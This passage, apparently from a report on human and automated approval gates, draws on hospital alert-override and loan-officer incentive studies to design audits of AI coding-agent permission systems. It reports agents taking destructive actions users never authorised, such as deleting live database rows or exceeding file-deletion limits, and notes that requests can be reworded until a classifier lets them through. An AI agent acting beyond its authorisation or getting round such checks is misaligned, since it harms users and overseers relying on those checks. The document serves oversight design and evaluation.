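| Drug combinations, primary care (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*) | 60% | 68% of 496 |
| Weak kidneys, outpatients (*Understanding physicians’ behavior*) | 78% | 29% of 289 |
| High doses, intensive care (Wong and colleagues) | 93% | 89% of 1,418 |
| Mixed, emergency department (Park and colleagues) | 93% | 96% of 355 |

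In these four studies, the doctors with the highest override rates made the best decisions. This doesn't establish a general rule, because the samples differ. The primary care cases came from the 62 doctors who overrode warnings most often, and the Seoul researchers deliberately chose 20 warnings that doctors often overrode. But auditors who used override rates to choose among these four settings would have chosen the wrong one.

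### How most overrides can be right while patients come to harm

In the Seoul study, both readings were true of the same doctors. Only 28 of the 382 sampled warnings, or 7.3%, were relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 warnings, and 340 of those overrides, or 96%, were justified. But the other 15 overrides all involved relevant warnings, so doctors caught only 13 of the 28 relevant warnings, or 46%. When this many warnings are false alarms, nearly any habit of overriding looks good on average, even overriding every warning without reading it.

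Patients also seem to fare worse after inappropriate overrides. Five studies in Poly and colleagues' review compared harm after appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and all five found more after inappropriate ones. In one, which covered several types of warning in intensive care, the rate of definite or possible harm from the drug was 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The comparison was not randomised, but the difference was large and stayed about the same after adjusting for patients' age, sex and severity of illness.

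For the high-dose warnings, the review gives event rates of 5.0% after inappropriate overrides and 1.3% after appropriate ones. That difference is weak evidence that inappropriate overrides are more dangerous, because the 5.0% comes from a single patient. Wong and colleagues found 159 inappropriate overrides, but only 20 led to a patient receiving the drug, perhaps because pharmacists or nurses stepped in, and one of those 20 patients had an event. The 1.3% comes from 10 events among 791 doses given after appropriate overrides. Even if inappropriate overrides were no more dangerous than appropriate ones, the 20 doses would include at least one of the 11 events about a quarter of the time. Among all overrides, whether or not the patient received the drug, the rates are 0.6% and 0.8%.

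Counting harm is a poor way to measure a reviewer, because later safeguards kept 139 of the 159 wrong decisions from causing harm, and ten of the eleven injuries followed decisions that the judges considered correct. If an AI gate has backups or automated tests behind it, its incident log will likewise omit most wrong approvals and include some right ones.

### The audit, step by step

The hospital studies, together with the advice of Reid and colleagues, suggest the following procedure for an AI gate.

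1. Write down what makes a proposal bad, with examples for each type, before anyone opens a case.
2. Draw random samples of approvals and refusals separately. Follow each refused proposal for a few days to see whether it came back and went through.
3. Rebuild the file as it stood when the reviewer answered. Remove her answer, her name and everything that happened afterwards.
4. Mix in some proposals, good and bad, whose right answer the organisation already knows.
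5. Have two judges decide each case separately, with as much time as they need, and ask a third to settle disagreements.
6. Scale up the results and report both error rates: the share of bad proposals approved and the share of good proposals refused.
7. Break both down by severity, workload and time of day.

Following up refusals matters because logs can count a refusal that the reviewer soon reversed. An earlier study in Seoul, based on logs alone, had put the override rate at 61.9%. When Park and colleagues read the records, they found that doctors often deleted an order after a warning and entered it again within 48 hours. At least 155 of the 182 cases that the log classed as accepted warnings were overrides. Similarly, a developer may refuse an agent's command and approve it ten minutes later.

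The opposite error occurs when the log shows a warning as ignored but the doctor acted on it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override a warning that two drugs interact and then order an ECG or stop one of the drugs. At an AI gate, the judges should check whether a reviewer who approved a risky change also arranged a way to undo it.

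Breaking results down by severity can change the picture completely. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. The pooled rate is 33%, which describes none of the three. (The levels also differ in how forcefully they interrupt the doctor, and trials of blocking orders outright are a separate matter.)

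Breaking results down by time and workload can reveal causes that an average hides. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched doctors and nurses on three London heart wards respond to 119 warnings. Prescribers overrode 80% during ward rounds and 51% at other times. Most of the difference came from a prompt to assess the risk of blood clots, which they overrode 14 times out of 15 on rounds and 6 times out of 19 otherwise. The prompt came at the wrong time of day for junior doctors, who explained that they did these assessments in the afternoon because the round would have moved on to the next patient before they finished. Bell and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate, so the higher rate on rounds doesn't prove that care was worse.

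Such breakdowns need large samples. Splitting 500 of Reviewer B's approvals into ten groups leaves an average of only 0.5 wrong approvals in each. It makes sense to sample severe cases more heavily and correct for that when scaling up from the sample.

### How the audit itself goes wrong

Judges who know that a proposal ended badly tend to find warning signs that nobody would have noticed beforehand. An organisation can test for this by giving some cases to a second pair of judges with the outcome included. If they condemn many more approvals than the judges who did not see the outcome, hindsight is strongly affecting judgments, and any later note left in the files will have distorted the main results. Wong and colleagues guarded against the same bias in the other direction by not telling the people who assessed harm whether the override had been appropriate.

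Judges also disagree with each other. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The studies in Poly and colleagues' review reported kappas from 0.79 to 0.97. In Seoul, kappa was only 0.47 for whether a warning was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded properly, so the count of 15 missed warnings is rough. Agreement about AI agents may be closer to the Seoul level. When reviewers rated the risk of 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their kappa was 0.52.

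Even a high kappa needs checking. Wong and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 and raw agreement of 88%. If about nine in ten overrides are appropriate, two judges giving yes-or-no verdicts will agree about 80% of the time by chance, and 88% agreement then gives a kappa of only about 0.4. The two reported figures therefore can't both describe yes-or-no verdicts. An audit should publish the raw counts, including how often both judges independently found the same approval wrong. The known cases mixed into the batch show how often the judges mistakenly fault sound proposals, which matters greatly when wrong approvals are rare.

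Some faults stay hidden for months. An AI-written change may contain a security hole that neither the reviewer nor the judges recognise, and the audit will count it as a correct approval. To correct for this, the organisation can keep the sample and rejudge it after a year, using what has been learned since. If the judges then find more bad proposals, the original estimate of the catch rate was too high. The organisation should include these late discoveries in its estimate of harm, but count them against the reviewer only if the file she saw contained some sign of the fault.

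## Deciding which AI agent requests a person should see

A coding agent can ask for permission hundreds of times a day, so whoever designs its review process has to decide which requests a person should see. Claude Code used to stop for the user before most commands and file changes. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a new default, auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, judges in the user's place whether an action is safe and authorised. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

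Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that before this change, users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the company's earlier account, but rejected 39% of plans. A plan describes the agent's proposed changes, and the agent normally edits nothing until the user accepts the plan.

Many users had stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to run programs and move or delete files. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. A few of these users allowed any command. Far more allowed any Python or Node script, which is nearly as permissive because a script can delete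 files just as easily. The news site The Decoder reported from Anthropic's usage data that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises as they gain experience.

Users who are asked for approval too often may turn off review altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that in 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

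### Why users reject plans and approve commands

Incentives could explain the gap between plans and commands. A programmer who accepts a bad plan gets the wrong program, often within the hour, and has to have it redone. Rejecting the plan is easy because the menu includes "No, keep planning" and lets her say what to change. Refusing a command takes effort but brings her no closer to the program she wants, and the person it protects may be a colleague whose files the command would have deleted. In the earlier notation, *a* is high for plans and low for many commands.

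*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), fits this reading. Asked why they interrupt an agent, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task and 51% that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. These developers will have to keep working with the code, but the effects of a command may never appear in it.

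But plans may need more correction. When a user types one vague sentence, the agent's plan will often differ from what she had in mind, while most commands are harmless. A perfectly diligent reviewer might reject 39% of the plans and 3% of the commands. Plans are also easier to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), users see the most information when they approve plans and file edits, and the least when they approve a raw command on a single line. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts like this were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files.

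### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

Planted errors can show whether reviewers catch dangerous requests, which approval rates can't. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but weren't told which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

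Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts before the planted command may have been clicking faster from the start.

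About five in six testers approved a dangerous command before they had had much time to tire, so fatigue within the session can't explain the initial approval rate. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may already have had a habit of clicking through dialogue boxes. They also had little reason to care. The projects weren't theirs, and they would have lost nothing if the test environment had been wiped, so *a* was probably close to zero. Programmers at work have more to lose and may well catch more dangerous commands.

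*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approve by default. It is hard to tell from these self-reports how much more closely practitioners look at those requests.

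People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. They read plain-language descriptions, made only 18 decisions and never went more than a few minutes without seeing an unwanted action. All of this helps, the last because people become less vigilant when errors are rare. The unwanted actions were also far milder than a destructive command, and whether some of them were unwanted was a matter of taste.

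The comparison with the classifier also needs some caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when agents run for longer without interruption. It published no rate of wrong denials for either the testers or the classifier in this study, so the 89% doesn't show how often the classifier blocked acceptable commands. In the company's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic wrote at the time that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) finds the result about people believable and also notes that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

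### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic then examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

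Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who worked in auto mode may have had safer projects or more experience, or may have given clearer instructions. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. If the monitoring flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would have turned up in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. To compare the modes properly, Anthropic would have to assign new users to one of them at random and count the harm in all of their sessions.

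### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test why people approve dangerous commands by planting the same dangerous step, such as deleting a shared branch, in either a plan or a request to approve a command, and describing it equally clearly in both. If users reject plans more often than commands only because plans need more correction, participants should catch the step equally often in both places.

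The researchers would also randomly vary the consequences of approving and refusing. The planted command would damage a project that some testers get to keep, while for others it would damage a stranger's files. After a refusal, the agent would either continue immediately by another route or stop for five minutes. If incentives matter, testers will catch the command more often when the project is their own or refusing causes no delay, even at the first prompt. If habituation matters, they will catch it less often after more harmless prompts, so its position must also be random. Both effects could occur together. At the end, every tester would judge the command again without time pressure, which would show how many had been able to recognise it.

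Such an experiment would need many testers, because a tester who sees several dangerous commands will guess the purpose, so each can contribute only one answer. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, to 20%, it would need about 530 testers per condition. A study the size of Anthropic's could compare only two conditions.

### What the reviewer sees on the screen

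Some requests look harmless because the reason to refuse them appeared several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to object.

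Eighty unpaid volunteers from social media each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
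| Also the user's original instructions and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, arranged around what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoice request, the last of these screens shows the reviewer that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. She has to compare this with the instructions herself.

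Volunteers who saw the fuller screens refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, which accounts for part of the improvement. By the formula for *d′* given earlier, their ability to tell the two apart rose from 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the last screen. If they had only become more willing to refuse, then at the point where they refused 14% of harmless requests, they would have caught about 57% of harmful ones, up from 45%. They caught 76%, so better judgment contributed more than willingness to refuse.

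Most of the gain came from showing volunteers the facts, and it is uncertain whether arranging those facts helps further. After adjustment, volunteers approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the arranged screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the arranged screen and the same number with the log.

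If a wrong approval does 1,000 units of harm and a wrong denial does 20, as in the earlier illustration, showing reviewers the last screen instead of the short description reduces expected harm when more than about one request in 265 is harmful. This doesn't count the reviewer's time. It also assumes that reviewers would stay as alert at that rate as the volunteers did when half of the requests were harmful, which is doubtful.

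### What each design gives up

A reviewer has time to examine better evidence only if few requests reach her. OpenAI has published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a command can reach. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After three of the denials, the agent stopped to ask the user. At 33 seconds per request, a person would need more than six and a half hours to review all 720, but less than two minutes to review those three.

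A designer can reduce the number of requests without a classifier, by using a sandbox, having the user approve a whole plan, or letting the user set rules in advance. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for every new capability. A user who approves only the plan will not see where the agent departs from it, and a standing rule can be broader than the user intended.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers, either. In one of Yan's groups, a model let some harmless actions through, which cut the prompts from 18 to 10. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who saw every request. Another group wrote its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about,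 and blocked only about 40% overall. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire most people, so these results are weak evidence about a programmer who gets hundreds. The modelling in *Oversight Has a Capacity* still suggests that showing her fewer than all the requests is safest.

If a screen's summary of an action's consequences is wrong, the reviewer may trust it and approve a harmful action with more confidence than she would have had without it. The software also needs a complete record of where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that could supply such summaries, and it detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but 64% when the record was incomplete.

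An automated check lacks the knowledge that only the user has. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that, in most cases, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

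In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated checkers of three coding agents on requests that left such limits unstated. In one request, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without mentioning that it could delete only the user's own files. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that exceeded the limits, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of the legitimate actions. The contrast with 89% in the tester study is understandable, because a command that is dangerous in itself is much easier to recognise than an ordinary deletion of somebody else's files.

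In 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the agent had broken a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to a certain user and project. The checkers' approval rates for these 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no action outside those limits in 384 runs. The added sentences left nothing out because they came from the benchmark's answer key, but real users will forget to state some limits.

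Even so, a designer would do well to ask the user for these limits at the start of a task instead of asking her to approve forty deletions one by one. A person's time is better spent reviewing what the classifier blocks than checking everything it allows. Checking the allowed actions would achieve little if she behaved like Anthropic's testers, who refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are bad, and the classifier misses 17% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the good ones. It would then block about 48 actions, of which 8 are bad. A person reviewing those would find one bad action in every six requests, instead of one in a thousand if she reviewed every action, but she would not see the two bad actions that the classifier missed.

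For that reason, a person should review some actions whatever the classifier concludes. Changes to live systems and deletions of shared data are obvious candidates, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In Claude Code, users can write rules that force a prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode. They can also forbid an action during a conversation, but the software may lose that instruction when it condenses a long session, so a rule is safer.

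The designer should also check what reviewers gain by approving the requests they still see. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic, approving the action then switches auto mode back on. This gives a user who wants to get on with her work a reason to approve the kind of action the classifier keeps blocking. Designers of similar gates can avoid this by making a refusal end the interruptions as quickly as an approval does.

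## Choosing what reviewers are paid for: evidence from loan officers

Employers can also encourage approval by paying for it. The best evidence on how pay changes a reviewer's judgment comes from banks, where a loan officer reads an application and decides whether to lend. An approval brings the bank new business immediately and may earn the officer a commission. If the borrower stops paying months later, the bank bears the loss, because the sums the officer lends are far larger than any penalty the bank could collect from her. Economists call this limited liability. Someone who approves a dangerous AI model for release has even less to lose in proportion to the harm.

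### Three contracts for the same job

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper paid 206 loan officers from Indian banks to judge old applications for small business loans. The typical officer had ten years' experience. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. In each session, an officer judged six files without knowing the mix: four repaid loans, one that had defaulted and one application the lender had rejected. The researchers randomly assigned a pay contract to each session and collected 14,675 decisions.

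| | Baseline | Penalty | Volume pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for approving a loan that is repaid | 20 rupees | 50 rupees | 20 rupees |
| Pay for approving a loan that defaults | 0 | −100 | 20 |
| Pay for refusing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Defaulting loans refused | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| Repaid loans refused | 22% | 25% | 13% |
| Correct decisions | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Bank's profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |

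These are raw averages from sessions with immediate pay. An employer who looked only at the share of correct decisions would have seen almost no difference between the contracts. Officers on volume pay approved more loans, both good and bad, and since most of the loans were good, their extra correct approvals made up for the defaults they missed.

The researchers measured effort by counting how many sections of a file an officer opened. In some sessions, officers had to buy most sections from an allowance they could otherwise keep. They spent an average of 3.2 credits per file under the penalty contract, 2.5 on volume pay and 2.0 at baseline. After adjustment, the penalty clearly raised effort, while volume pay made no measurable difference. These estimates don't support the paper's conclusion, which associates volume pay with low effort. Officers on volume pay seem to have put in about as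 much effort as at baseline but demanded more evidence before refusing a loan.

*d′*, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, supports the same conclusion. Calculated from the repaid and defaulting loans in the table, it is 0.19 at baseline, 0.25 on volume pay and 0.40 with the penalty. The likely reason is how much an officer gained or lost by recognising a bad loan. At baseline, refusing a defaulting loan left her 10 rupees better off than approving it. With the penalty it left her 100 rupees better off, and on volume pay 20 rupees worse off.

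The penalty had limited benefits. Officers still approved 61% of the defaulting loans, probably because many files gave little warning. They also did no better on the applications that the lender had turned down, refusing 48% of them compared with 51% at baseline. When Cole and colleagues compared the same officers and the same files across contracts, approvals of defaulting loans fell by only 6 percentage points instead of 11, and the 6-point fall could be due to chance.

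The penalty raised the bank's profit by $149 to $176 per approved loan, or 2 to 3% of the median loan. Volume pay had no clear effect on profit across all sessions, but it cut profit by $166 per approved loan in sessions where officers had to buy information. It didn't do more damage partly because borrowers paid interest of 15 to 30%, which made the additional good loans valuable. The profit figures also leave out applications the lender had turned down, because nobody knows whether those loans would have been repaid. Officers on volume pay approved 71% of those applications.

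Paying reviewers by volume may do more harm in AI review than in lending. Compared with baseline, volume pay made loan officers 9 percentage points less likely to catch a bad loan and 9 points less likely to refuse a good one. If a wrong approval does 1,000 units of harm and a wrong denial does 20, as in the earlier illustration, the same change does net harm whenever more than about one in fifty of the AI's proposals is bad.

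### Why officers on volume pay didn't approve everything

Officers on volume pay refused about one in six files, even though each refusal cost them 20 rupees. An officer who cared only about money would have approved every file. Cole and colleagues attribute the refusals to concern for reputation and careers. Under every contract, older officers put in less effort, and employees of private banks, where promotion probably depends more on merit, put in more. The officers also knew that researchers were recording their work, which may have made them want to look competent.

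Effort varied more between officers than between contracts. An officer at the 75th percentile of effort opened about 45% more sections than one at the 25th, while moving from the baseline contract to the penalty raised the number by 23%. Choosing diligent reviewers may therefore achieve more than offering a bonus. Personality tests are an uncertain way to find them, because conscientiousness scores did not clearly predict effort, although officers who wrongly ranked themselves in the top tenth did open fewer sections. An organisation would probably learn more by watching candidates handle a few real files.

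### A volume bonus in a real bank

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studies the effects of volume pay in a real job, which an hour-long experiment can't show. One of the largest American banks ran a pilot scheme to get loan officers to go out and find new customers. In 2005, about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division moved from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions.

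The officers made 31% more loans, and the average loan grew by 15%. They did this by approving a larger share of applications, which were no more numerous or better than before. Over 17% of their borrowers received more than they had asked for, compared with about 3.5% of those whose officers were on a fixed salary. The share of loans at least 90 days overdue within a year was 5.2%, compared with 4.2%, an increase of 24%.

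The additional loans may have been worse than the averages indicate. If the loans that officers would have made anyway had continued to default at 4.2%, the extra 31% must have defaulted at about 8.4% to produce the higher average. The 8.4% figure is an upper estimate, because some of the increase came from lending larger amounts to borrowers who would have received a loan anyway.

The bank assigned officers to the bonus according to which of two old computer systems held their personnel records. This assignment was not random, but the two groups had similar applications and results the year before. More seriously, the pilot changed the officers' job as well as their pay, since the bank now expected them to act as salespeople. The results therefore show the combined effect of the new pay and the new role.

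Two safeguards failed to prevent the rise in defaults. Officers could lose the bonus if a later review found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory, and every loan needed approval from a branch manager whose pay depended on sound credit decisions. The bank's risk department monitored the pilot every month but did not recommend abolishing the bonus until early 2006, when management agreed and ended it. The scheme had run for a year, even though missed loan payments are far easier to count than most harms from AI.

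### When the records look safe

The later review may have failed because the loans looked sound on paper. Approved borrowers in the bonus group had credit scores as good as those in the comparison group, and officers gave them similar internal risk ratings. But officers in the bonus group seem to have used what they learned from talking to clients differently. They gave less weight to their own ratings and nearly twice as much to outside credit scores, and they apparently ignored bad signs that did not appear in the figures. The internal ratings predicted which loans would default when officers were on a fixed salary, but not in the bonus group.

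Agarwal and Ben-David also built a statistical model of defaults from the bank's 2004 loans, but it failed to predict defaults in the bonus group, mainly among unusually large loans. An organisation that trains a risk score on its reviewers' past approvals will probably have the same problem if it later changes how it pays those reviewers.

Volume pay may also make reviewers record more favourable assessments. In the Indian experiment, officers scored each application from 0 to 100. These scores had no effect on their pay, and the officers knew nobody would review them. The introduction to *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* reports that volume pay inflated the scores by up to 0.3 standard deviations. If so, the loans approved under volume pay would have been worse than usual but looked safer in the bank's files.

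The detailed estimates show less inflation, about 0.15 standard deviations, and almost none when the comparison holds the officer and the loan fixed. The raw average rating was higher under the penalty contract (74.0) than under volume pay (72.5). The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that volume pay changed the ratings officers recorded.

Better evidence comes from *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), which examined 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank that had taken judgment out of the decision. An officer entered the customer's income, debts and other details, and software calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 24. If the rating was worse than a fixed cut-off, the software refused the loan and the officer could not overrule it. But she could change the details and request a new rating. Her bonus, worth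 up to a quarter of her salary, depended on the loans she made and not on whether customers repaid them.

In one case, an officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The software rated the customer 12, and the application failed because the cut-off was 11. The officer then changed the income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. When the officer changed the debts to €19,000, it failed again, so the officer went back to €10,000 and made the loan.

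Several findings suggest that many repeated entries were not honest corrections, though some were. Officers made more attempts when the first rating fell just short of the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the extra attempts shifted to loans just short of the new cut-off. After that change, 10.1% of loans at the new cut-off that had taken more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those that had taken two or fewer. Away from the cut-off, the number of attempts made no clear difference to defaults. Loans also defaulted more often when officers had spent less time on each attempt.

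These results contradict Inderst, an economist at the University of Frankfurt, who had argued that credit scoring would let banks give officers strong incentives without compromising the approval process. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the European study, finds that manipulation was widespread and estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year.

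The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, which made this hard to notice. Berg and colleagues could study the earlier attempts because a little-used risk-management system had saved them, mostly without the officers' knowledge. An AI gate should also log every attempt and show the reviewer how many there were. Otherwise, a developer can reword a request until an automated check lets it through, or a team can rerun a safety test with different settings until its model passes, and the reviewer may see only the final result. Rapid changes to the answers that caused a refusal deserve a closer look.

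Incentives can also make records more informative. In 2002 and 2003, many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority over lending. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) found that the banks' internal risk ratings then predicted loan outcomes better. The reform gave officers more reason to gather information by changing their authority, not by adding a bonus. It also came soon after China joined the World Trade Organization, when much else in banking may have been changing.

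### Choosing a contract for a reviewer of AI

Suppose an organisation pays a reviewer *g* for approving a good proposal, takes away *l* for approving a bad one and pays *r* for any refusal. If she thinks only of this money, she refuses when the probability that the proposal is bad exceeds

(*g* − *r*)/(*g* + *l*)

For the Indian contracts, this gives 50% at baseline and 33% with the penalty. On volume pay, no probability is high enough.

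To lower the reviewer's threshold to 2%, the organisation could pay her $1 for each good approval and nothing for a refusal, and deduct $49 for each bad approval. Few people would accept such a contract, and a reviewer with several bad approvals might owe more than she earns. If the organisation instead paid 96 cents for each refusal, a penalty of only $1 would give the same threshold. But refusing a bad proposal rather than approving it would then leave her only $1.96 better off, compared with $49 under the first contract, so she would have much less reason to search for problems. She could also refuse everything and earn almost as much as a careful colleague, so the organisation would need to check her refusals as well as her approvals.

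Paying reviewers by volume is the easiest option to rule out. An organization can do this without calling it a bonus, for instance by basing promotions on the number of cases closed or by hiring a contractor that charges for each completed approval.

A penalty makes sense where bad approvals soon become obvious, as they may when a code change breaks a service. The penalty made the Indian officers only slightly more cautious, lowering their approval rate by three points from baseline. But they were judging old files and had no opportunity to conceal a mistake. An employee who loses money for a bad approval has a reason to hide it, so someone else should investigate failures.

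A flat salary is a sensible starting point for most other gates because it gives the reviewer no financial reason to prefer either answer. However, it leaves denial friction in place and doesn't motivate a reluctant reviewer to read the file. The American bank's officers on fixed salaries made fewer bad loans than their colleagues on the bonus, and their risk ratings were still informative about risk.

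### When to pay

Pay that depends on outcomes has to wait until the outcomes are known, and the delay weakens its effect. In some of the Indian sessions, officers received the same money three months later, and their effort fell by 5 to 14%. The penalty contract raised spending on information by about 1.2 credits per file above baseline when pay was immediate, but not when it was delayed. Delay may also make volume pay less harmful, since the bank's profit per approved loan was higher when the volume bonus came late, but that difference could be due to chance.

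An employer who waits longer to pay a bonus will discover more of the bad approvals, but the bonus will be worth less to the reviewer. Imagine a reviewer who will receive $1,000 on a set date unless one of her bad approvals has come to light by then. She discounts future money at 10% a year and has a 15% chance of leaving each year, in which case she loses the bonus. Each year of waiting therefore multiplies the bonus's present value by 0.85/1.10, or about 0.77. Assume also that 40% of the bad approvals still hidden come to light each year.

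| Years until payment | Chance that a bad approval has come to light | Value of the bonus today | Expected cost to her of a bad approval | The same, if leavers keep the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $773 | $309 | $364 |
| 2 | 64% | $597 | $382 | $529 |
| 3 | 78% | $461 | $362 | $589 |
| 4 | 87% | $357 | $310 | $594 |
| 5 | 92% | $276 | $254 | $573 |

The best time to pay the bonus is after two years if reviewers who leave lose it, and after three or four years if they keep it. Letting leavers keep the bonus costs the employer more, but it raises the largest possible deterrent by more than half. These figures probably overstate how well delayed pay works. At the same rates, a three-month delay would reduce the bonus's value by only 6%, yet in the experiment a delay of that length eliminated the penalty's effect on effort. The loan officers may have been more impatient than the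 reviewer in this calculation, or may have doubted that the money would arrive.

An employer could instead pay the money up front and take it back later. Cole and colleagues tested a version of this by giving some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, which they could lose through bad decisions. Officers seemed to buy more information and approve slightly fewer loans than under the ordinary penalty contract, but neither difference was clear, and profits did not improve. The sum was worth less than two hours' wages, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of putting a year's bonus at risk. Whatever the amount, it is better to take back part of it for each bad approval than all of it for the first, because a reviewer who suspects that she has already lost everything has no financial reason to be careful with the next case.

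No payment date works well for harms that stay hidden for many years. If only 5% of the hidden bad approvals came to light each year, a bad approval would cost the reviewer in the example at most about $70, whatever the payment date.

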